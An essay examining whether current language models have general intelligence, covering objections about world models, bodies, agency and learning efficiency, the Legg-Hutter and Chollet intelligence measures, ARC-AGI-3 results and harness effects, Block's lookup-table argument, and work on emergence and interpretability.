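Solving a famous open problem is stronger evidence, because such a problem has not stayed open for lack of interest. Very few people have done it, so in mathematics it is reasonable to count it towards the superhuman tier. "Revolutionary" could also mean changing how other people do science, and it takes time to tell whether a proof has done that. Even if the proof counts as revolutionary, a breakthrough in one field is evidence of depth, not breadth. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at predicting protein structures, but no one thinks it has general intelligence.

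The argument doesn't need this tier anyway. Hardly anyone makes a revolutionary discovery, and we don't conclude that everyone else lacks general intelligence.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

The fourth step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. For example, if a stranger can explain a joke, repair a computer program and plan a wedding, general intelligence explains this better than luck does.

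Vannacci (2026) replied in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we can explain what models do without attributing general intelligence to them, because engineers built them to predict the next token and this known mechanism is enough. We have no such alternative explanation for what people do. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, he adds that a system can be enormously complex without being mysterious. He doesn't rule out AGI in principle, but he would want evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully explain a system's behaviour.

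This test is too strict. The first stage of training rewards next-token prediction, but we learn little from that about how a trained model solves a particular problem. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and that doesn't explain how someone proves a theorem. The test would also exclude any system that scientists fully understood, yet people would still be intelligent if scientists someday explained the brain completely. Vannacci could answer that humans must count as intelligent because we got the concept from them. But then his objection would depend on the special status of humans rather than on the mechanism being known.

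He is right that we know different things about people and models, and that this should affect what we infer. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point by imagining a lookup table that gives good answers without any intelligence.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) denies that the two sides are offering rival explanations. He thinks computers are designed to mimic intelligence, much as stage magicians mimic magic, so better results are only better mimicry. A reader of his post asked whether, if he is right, there is anything a computer could never do. If there isn't, Feser can accept every result that Chen and colleagues cite, and he disagrees with them only about whether intelligence requires more than performance.

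### World models

Another objection is that language models lack a world model, a representation of their physical surroundings. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On this view, a system that can predict what would happen to a burning candle under a jar has at least some of that ability.

That reply won't persuade anyone who uses "intelligence" to mean something inside the system. Ali Hasan pointed out on Daily Nous that it conflicts with John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which the comment doesn't address. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it correctly by following a rulebook, without understanding his answers.

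However, the reply makes the objection testable. A commenter on Leiter Reports cited the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but put labels in the wrong places, such as "ear" on a foot. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, blamed the way developers had attached separately trained image components to language models, and expected the problem to disappear within one to three years. ARC-AGI-3 now provides stronger evidence against the objection. Players must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its rules, and Astra's near-perfect score in one harness suggests it can do this, at least in puzzle games.

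### Bodies

Chen and colleagues see requiring a body for intelligence as a bias in favour of humans. They argue that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with their definition. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, which makes humans the standard. Story counts motor control among our core cognitive abilities, so an alien that could only talk might be very intelligent but would not have general intelligence in their sense.

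They could answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task, but then they would have to explain what makes a task cognitive, which Feser complains they never do. If a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, the definition is circular. They could also follow Google DeepMind and limit the definition to non-physical tasks. This would solve the problem only by excluding bodily skills, without showing that those skills have nothing to do with intelligence.

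Will Conner thinks the appeal to Stephen Hawking misses why people care about bodies. On the view he describes, a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. Hawking did this all his life, and he grew up able to move. His case shows that someone can lose most movement and remain just as intelligent, but it doesn't show that intelligence could develop without a body. If feedback is what matters, though, a body is only one way to get it. A coding agent also gets feedback when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

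### Agency

Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to give them a task, but they say intelligence doesn't require such autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. Conner found this reply thin and would have asked a student for much more argument.

The fullest version of the objection, on Leiter Reports, defines intelligence as competence directed at a goal. General intelligence includes coping with open-ended situations where nobody has specified the task, so the system must decide what is worth doing. On this view, a system without that ability is a versatile tool, and the general intelligence belongs to its user. The Oracle is not a counterexample, because people believed it had divine purposes of its own.

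Another commenter replied that models already set subgoals and return to them when a strategy fails. In the commenter's view, models lack independent goals mostly because companies choose to make them predictable. Researchers have also studied agents that develop their own goals.

The objection combines an ability with a motive. Deciding what is worth doing is a cognitive task that people perform, so it belongs in any test based on the comment's definition. Testers could, for example, ask a model to choose between research projects and see how the chosen ones turn out. ARC-AGI-3 includes a simple version of the task, since players have to infer the goal without written instructions. Wanting to pursue a goal without being asked is a motive. An employee who does only what the boss assigns may lack ambition, but we wouldn't say that she lacks intelligence. The critics have found an ability that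 the comment should have discussed, but they haven't shown that models lack it.

### Learning efficiency

Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't count against the models' general intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year.

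The reply works for a skill that someone already has, such as chess, but not for the ability to acquire new skills, which François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, treats as central to intelligence. If both masters had to learn an unfamiliar game, most of us would bet on the one who learned chess in a year, because general intelligence includes being able to learn new things. Elisa Freschi, on Daily Nous, took the huge difference in data between babies and models as a sign that babies recognise patterns, whereas models learn through sheer volume.

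A model can also learn after training, by picking up a rule from the text in its context without any change to its weights. Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a model may learn a new game quickly even if it needed an enormous amount of training. But the model will have to start again in the next session unless the harness saves what it learned. This inability to retain new knowledge probably weakens the case for general intelligence in current models more than the amount of text used in training does.

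### "General intelligence" and "AGI"

The comment also switches between "general intelligence" and "AGI". *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, objects that people adopted "AGI" for something beyond ordinary AI and often use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". Chen and colleagues distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, but calling it AGI still brings to mind the android Commander Data from *Star Trek*.

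Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that calling current models AGI weakens the term. They trace AGI to robust, flexible competence in many environments, including new ones, and cite a 2007 paper in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. By that standard, they judged the models of early 2026 too brittle, too dependent on human help and lacking in persistent goals. Legg later co-wrote DeepMind's scale, which defines AGI by performance on tasks, so the meaning has shifted even among the people who popularised the term.

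The choice of term affects what readers expect. Readers told that a model has general intelligence may picture an ordinary person's range of abilities, with ordinary gaps, but if told that AGI has arrived, they may expect a system that can run a laboratory unsupervised for a year. The five steps above don't justify that second expectation.

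## Grading models by how efficiently they learn something new

Some researchers think training time matters when judging intelligence, even if it may not when judging a chess master's skill. Their reason is that a developer can raise a machine's skill at almost any task by giving it more practice. They would grade a system by how well it handles unfamiliar tasks and how little experience it needs to learn them.

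### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An agent chooses actions, and an environment responds to each one with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. Chess, a maze or a day's office work could all be environments in this sense. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

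*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- ***μ*** is one environment, and **Σ** adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- ***V*(*π*, *μ*)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- ***K*(*μ*)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−*K*(*μ*))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.

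There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. In a test question about which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

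Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with a 2-bit program and chess with a 5-bit program. (Real programs would be much longer.) The maze has a weight of 1/4 and chess has a weight of 1/32. A chess computer earns a reward of 0.1 in the maze and 1 at chess, while a modest general-purpose agent earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.3 at chess.

- **Chess computer:** 0.1/4 + 1/32 = 0.056
- **All-rounder:** 0.8/4 + 0.3/32 = 0.209

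The all-rounder scores nearly four times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly rank the real chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the table is of some use in many environments.

Nobody can calculate a real agent's true score. The score covers infinitely many environments, and there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something, because a shorter candidate may still be running and we can't always tell whether it will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but warned that building a test from the definition is not straightforward.

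The score also depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might need only 2 bits and the maze 5. The chess computer would then score 0.253 and the all-rounder 0.100, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the top. Another machine can bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that the measure was supposed to rank highest, arbitrarily close to the bottom.

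Their proof gives a large weight to an environment that permanently stops all rewards if the agent departs from one chosen way of behaving. A machine that gives such an environment a large weight is contrived, but they knew of no accepted way to identify a natural one, and they called the measure "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

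An agent scores higher on universal intelligence if it learns fast, because it starts without knowing which environment it is in and loses reward while it finds out. But the score doesn't depend on how the agent became good. If designers loaded an agent with solutions to a thousand simple environments, it would collect rewards from the first step, and they would count in full.

### Chollet's definition

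In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that an agent shouldn't get credit for skill that comes from its developers building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

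Chollet's simplest example is a program with a table that stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its move. With enough entries, the program could master any video game, but it would have hardly any ability to learn another.

Skill at chess is a reasonable sign of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and a good player must have used a more general ability to learn it. The same inference doesn't work for a machine, which may have become good in some other way.

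Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. For a single task, his formula has roughly this form:

skill × difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is the performance the system reaches. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution it starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Difficulty of generalisation runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the shortest program that handles the practice situations also handles the test, and rises the more that program would have to change. The full formula averages over tasks and gives more weight to the ones we value more. Chollet defines prior knowledge, experience and difficulty of generalisation by the lengths of shortest programs, so his measure can't be calculated exactly either.

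Imagine two systems that learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins 80% of its matches. One needs 20 practice games and the other 200,000. Let's say that skill is 0.8, difficulty is 0.5 and prior knowledge is 0.1 for both, while experience is 0.3 for the quick learner and 3.9 for the slow one. (Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may have to receive the same information many times.)

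- **Quick learner:** 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0
- **Slow learner:** 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.1

Two systems can tie on a test of skill even though one scores ten times as high on Chollet's measure because it learned faster. A third system might win just as often without any practice because its programmer wrote a winning strategy into it. It would score close to zero, because the built-in strategy left it almost nothing to generalise.

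Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for every possible agent. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules at finding the longest route. He would compare machines with people only on tasks that matter to people, and only if both start with similar knowledge.

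That condition is hard to meet with language models, because they have read so much that few tasks are certain to be new to them. To address this, he wrote puzzles that require hardly any learned knowledge.

### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published those puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or move one shape until it touches another. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, counting and geometry.

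Language models did badly for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition solved 24%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

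Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. ARC puzzles represent each colour with a number, such as 3 for green. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names in its reasoning during one check, although its instructions gave only the numbers and never mentioned ARC. The foundation concluded that the training data included a great deal of ARC material. It believes that leading models had practised on similar puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can also ask a model to invent puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful ones, millions of times over.

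### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player has to discover that by trying moves and watching what changes.

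Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later ones combine the rules the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that a million random moves would not solve any level after the first. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so that practice on the public games is of limited help.

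The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco to see how well people do. It paid them a fee for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each and without instructions. A game went into the benchmark only if at least two of its testers finished every level.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group but not of a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who played one public game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. Across the public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

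### How the games are scored

The score measures how many actions a system takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a level that the system completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a system scores 100% for taking 10 actions, 25% for taking 20, and 1% for taking 100. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. A system can earn slightly more than 100% by beating the human figure, up to a cap, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. Suppose a system matches the human figure on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and fails the last. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32%.

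The human figure is the median for the level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but switched to the median in spring 2026 because one lucky early move could decide the result. The median includes only players who completed the level, so on a hard level it reflects only a few people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

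Counting actions is a sensible way to measure experience, since a player learns about the game only by acting. But the count covers only experience during the test, and a model might have practised on thousands of similar games in training.

The formula also doesn't penalize a model for the amount of computing it uses to think. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Legg and Hutter would accept leaving computing out of the score. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

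### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best leading model scored 0.5%. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, at six reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

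Astra chooses an action at every turn. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes, so it loses the private reasoning behind its last move. The Provider Adapter keeps its private reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets too long.

The two well-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort settings. At the "high" setting, the gap is larger, at 54.8% against 99.9%.

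OpenAI had already seen the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded that it uses the same settings for every company's model to keep comparisons fair.

The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the role of the harness, which let Astra use an ability it already had. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help and scored only 38.3%, on easier games, so most of the gap between the two models' scores must come from the models themselves.

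Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("How will we know AGI has really arrived?"), points out that the 62.7% is closer to a measure of the model alone, while the 99.9% measures a complete, specially tuned system. Even the lower figure doesn't describe a bare model, because the Standard harness passes on its notes.

Which figure to use depends on the comparison. To compare Astra with another company's model, 62.7% is better, provided that the other model also used the Standard harness. Setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% would compare scores from different harnesses. I think 99.9% is fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The setup behind that figure is also closer to the product that OpenAI's customers use. Forrester placed Astra at "competent AGI" in the right harness, and on this test the harness raised Astra's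 score by 37 points.

Some harnesses give a system much more than memory. In early tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% probably came from the researchers. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, supplies no strategy for the games.

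At the "max" setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This comparison also comes from the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize found that leading models, once they have worked out the rules, generally play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Astra wrote itself notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

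Other companies soon caught up. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness, but it lists the higher figure for Astra. Success on the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

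ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It regards Astra as meaningful progress but does not claim Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, definite goals, and actions that always have the same result in the same situation. People can't count on any of these when they start a business or raise a child.

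The test is better at ruling out AGI than at confirming it. A system that can't learn a simple game as efficiently as people do falls short of ARC Prize's definition, but one that can may still be unable to learn many other things. When ARC Prize released its human results, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The gap between people and AI on this test has since closed. Anyone who still denies that Astra is AGI by ARC Prize's definition needs other evidence, such as a skill that people learn easily and Astra doesn't.

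Astra may also have practised on similar games. ARC Prize keeps most of its games private, but warns in its own paper that a developer could train a model on large numbers of invented lookalikes. If OpenAI did this, the 99.9% would be weaker evidence of how efficiently Astra learns, and the score alone can't show whether it did.

### Learning speed and the level reached

An agent that learns quickly may still end up performing worse than one that learns slowly. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that soon finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 at every step. Another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the quick agent is far ahead, with a total of about 90 against 36. The slow one overtakes it at around step 640 and stays ahead. They also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn faster but can do much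 less.

Defining intelligence as learning efficiency alone has a serious problem. An employer choosing between two systems may care only about how well they work after training. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people ordinarily mean by the word.

Chollet replies that we should compare efficiency only between systems that reach the same level of skill. We set a threshold that both can reach and compare how much experience each needs to get there. This excludes a system that learns fast but never reaches the threshold.

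The reply works, but the choice of threshold can determine the result. Legg and Hutter's quick agent is clearly more efficient if the threshold is a reward of 0.9 per step, but it never reaches a threshold of 1.0. A claim that one system learns more efficiently than another is therefore incomplete without the performance threshold used to compare them.

Chollet suggests using the skill of a human expert as the threshold when comparing people with a generally intelligent machine. ARC-AGI-3 sets a much lower threshold, which is to finish a game that some untrained people can finish in about 20 minutes. Astra's result is strong evidence that Astra can reach that level efficiently, but it doesn't show how much experience Astra would need to master a profession that takes people years to learn.

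## The view that the way an answer is produced matters

Chollet's imaginary game-playing program, which copies its moves from a stored table, plays with great skill but has hardly any ability to learn. Ned Block used a similar machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation although one was fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they processed information differently. He called this view psychologism. If it is true, no test score, however high, can settle whether a model is intelligent.

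### Block's lookup-table machine

Block argued against the idea behind the Turing test, but first made it as strong as he could. He removed the human judge, who may be gullible or may spot an intelligent machine by its odd style. He then defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type, so that it would also cover people who could answer well but are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

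He then described a machine with exactly that capacity. Suppose a conversation lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine uses the list as follows:

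1. Someone types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B.
3. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out its fourth sentence.
4. The machine repeats this search after every new sentence until the hour is over.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems to play brilliantly, but his games are not evidence that he is good at chess.

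Block explains in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because it only searches a list. The chess story might suggest that the problem is borrowing replies from other people, but the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. It lacks what he calls "richness" of information processing. He thinks this might have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more about it.

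Block doesn't require a machine to think as people do. He argues that if we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. His argument rules out at least one way of producing answers as unintelligent but leaves many others open.

A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If so, a better test of behaviour could show this, such as asking about this morning's news, which the programmers couldn't have known. Block had already replied that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. He also thought the programmers could in principle extend the list to control a robot. The robot's senses would have limited resolution and could receive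 only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so the list could include a response to each sequence of inputs.

### How large the table would have to be

A common objection is that nobody could ever build such a machine. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings of 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text, is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

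The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of the possible strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^100 strings left. Block's rough estimate for an hour's conversation, counting only meaningful sentences, was 10^1500.

Language models have between 10^10 and 10^12 weights, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024). Even on the very generous assumption that each weight could store a whole entry of the table, a trillion weights would be enough for every string of two tokens (2.5 billion) but not for every string of three (125 trillion). Language models respond to inputs thousands of tokens long, so none of them can be a literal table.

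A smaller machine might still get by on stored replies and tricks. Block suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, and storing the shared openings of conversations only once. He would also borrow tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, which looked for words such as "father" and gave a stock reply. Block concedes that such savings only postpone the explosion in size. But they show that a model far too small to be a complete table could still rely heavily on memory.

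Someone who defines intelligence by behaviour could also add a size limit, so that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this concedes his main claim, because the new condition is about what happens inside the system.

### Maudlin's reply

The philosopher Tim Maudlin responded directly to the size objection in two informal reader comments on the philosophy blog Daily Nous in February 2026. The post was about the *Nature* comment in which Chen and colleagues infer general intelligence from behaviour.

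He calls the objection "true but beside the point". Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks a system can do, and a definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, even physically impossible ones. If a large enough table could do all the tasks and still not be intelligent, the definition is wrong.

Maudlin also applies this to the inference from behaviour. In a grocery store, he can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown. If he learned that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know about how a system came about and how it works. When a person answers well, we know the answers came from a human brain and, if we have checked, not from a phone. When a computer gives the same answers, we know a large team of engineers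 built it to do so. Maudlin denies that this is a bias towards humans. He would find the inference much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

Maudlin is right about the definition and right that we should use all our information, but that information includes the model's size. No real model is a complete lookup table, so a complete lookup table can't explain its answers. Any rival explanation has to describe a mechanism that fits into the actual model, and Maudlin doesn't describe one. He cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. But this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen and colleagues disagree about.

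Block's argument shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. It doesn't establish how any particular language model produces its answers, or how rich the processing has to be to count as intelligent. It also has little bearing on levels of intelligence, because Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, and he explicitly sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another.

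### Testing whether a model only retrieves answers

Millière and Buckner treat Block's thought experiment as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that the evidence has to rule out. Psychologists who study animals similarly try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning before they credit an animal with reasoning. For a language model, the default explanation is that it retrieves memorised answers from its training text. This is a serious possibility because neural networks can memorise millions of arbitrary pairings.

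One way to challenge this view is to test networks on new combinations of familiar parts. In a set of tasks called SCAN, a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, then has to carry out commands it never saw in training. Early networks did badly, but several later ones with the same basic design as language models got good or perfect scores. Researchers often had to adjust the design or the training data to get these scores, so the results show that such networks can learn to do this, but not that every chatbot has.

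In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 the code of one text-based game and asked it to write a different one. The new game ran in 28% of cases, and in 57% when the model could see its error messages and try again. Millière and Buckner call this very tentative evidence that the model represented how objects in the game interact. AI solutions to open mathematical problems are now better evidence that models don't simply retrieve answers, at least where nobody had already published one.

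The survey concludes that language models are more than lookup tables, but this leaves open what they do instead. Millière and Buckner argue in its second part that inputs and outputs alone are too little evidence of the mechanism that connects them. They add that failures can mislead as well as successes, because a model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In the same way, a person can lose track of a very long sentence without having forgotten English grammar.

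They therefore want researchers to intervene on a model's internal activity, because information that a probe finds there may play no part in the answer. On the account they adopt, an internal pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, affects behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong about it.

Looking at mechanisms doesn't automatically favour the sceptics. Vannacci argued that next-token prediction is enough to explain what language models do. Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the Redescription Fallacy. A piano works by striking strings with hammers, but it can still produce harmony. A critic who claims that next-token prediction excludes reasoning has to show that no system trained to predict tokens could carry out the steps of reasoning.

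### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) are more specific about what the right kind of processing would be. They start from the scientific meaning of emergence, in which a system becomes organised in a way that permits a much simpler description. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and volume to predict how it will flow, without tracking its molecules.

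Researchers often say that an ability has "emerged" when a larger model suddenly does well on a test. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer and colleagues don't accept such a jump as proof of emergence, because a computer program can also fail until its programmer adds the last missing piece and then work perfectly. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers found new, simplified representations inside the network that explained it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, adopts a similar criterion.

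Even an emergent capability would not be enough for emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator contains many efficient procedures, but it can't notice that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose, as people can. Physicists, for example, apply the inverse-square law, in which a force or intensity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, to gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing "more with less", which means explaining more with a few basic ideas that are easy to modify. A large collection of separate skills doesn't fit this description, because it can do more only by adding more skills.

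Krakauer and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that language models had at best shown emergent capabilities, and that emergent intelligence was unproven. One of their comparisons comes from neuroscience. When monkeys and people learn two sets of paired symbols by trial and error, a similar structure forms in their brain activity. A person who hears the rule in words can form that structure within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. Models routinely follow verbal instructions, so the missing evidence presumably concerns the internal change rather than the behaviour.

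Their standard may be too high even for people. Much human expertise seems to consist of many familiar patterns, and few of us explain the world from a handful of principles. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), a paper about their distinction, describes AGI in its subtitle as an "Archipelago of Experts", which sounds much closer to a collection of calculators. The standard also combines compact ideas with low energy use, though a system could have one without the other. If a model used the same few principles as a physicist but ran on inefficient chips, its energy use would be a poor reason to call it less intelligent.

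### Three tiers of understanding

Krakauer and colleagues make a single distinction, between capability and intelligence. Beckmann and Queloz propose a graded scale based on what researchers find inside a model, with three tiers that each require a different kind of mechanism. They assume that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, a view many philosophers hold. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness will reject that assumption, and discoveries about a model's circuits are unlikely to change their mind.

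| Tier | What the model connects | Mechanism required |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different appearances of one thing or property | A feature that responds to all of them and affects the output |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Different things and properties, as facts about the world | Learned links between features, or an internal record that the model keeps up to date |
| Principled understanding | Many separate facts, through the rule behind them | A compact circuit that works out the answers |

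Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature is one example of **conceptual understanding**. Another model has a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. This tier also includes links that are part of a concept's meaning, such as the link from "cat" to "mammal". A model that only remembered which words tend to follow "cat" would not qualify.

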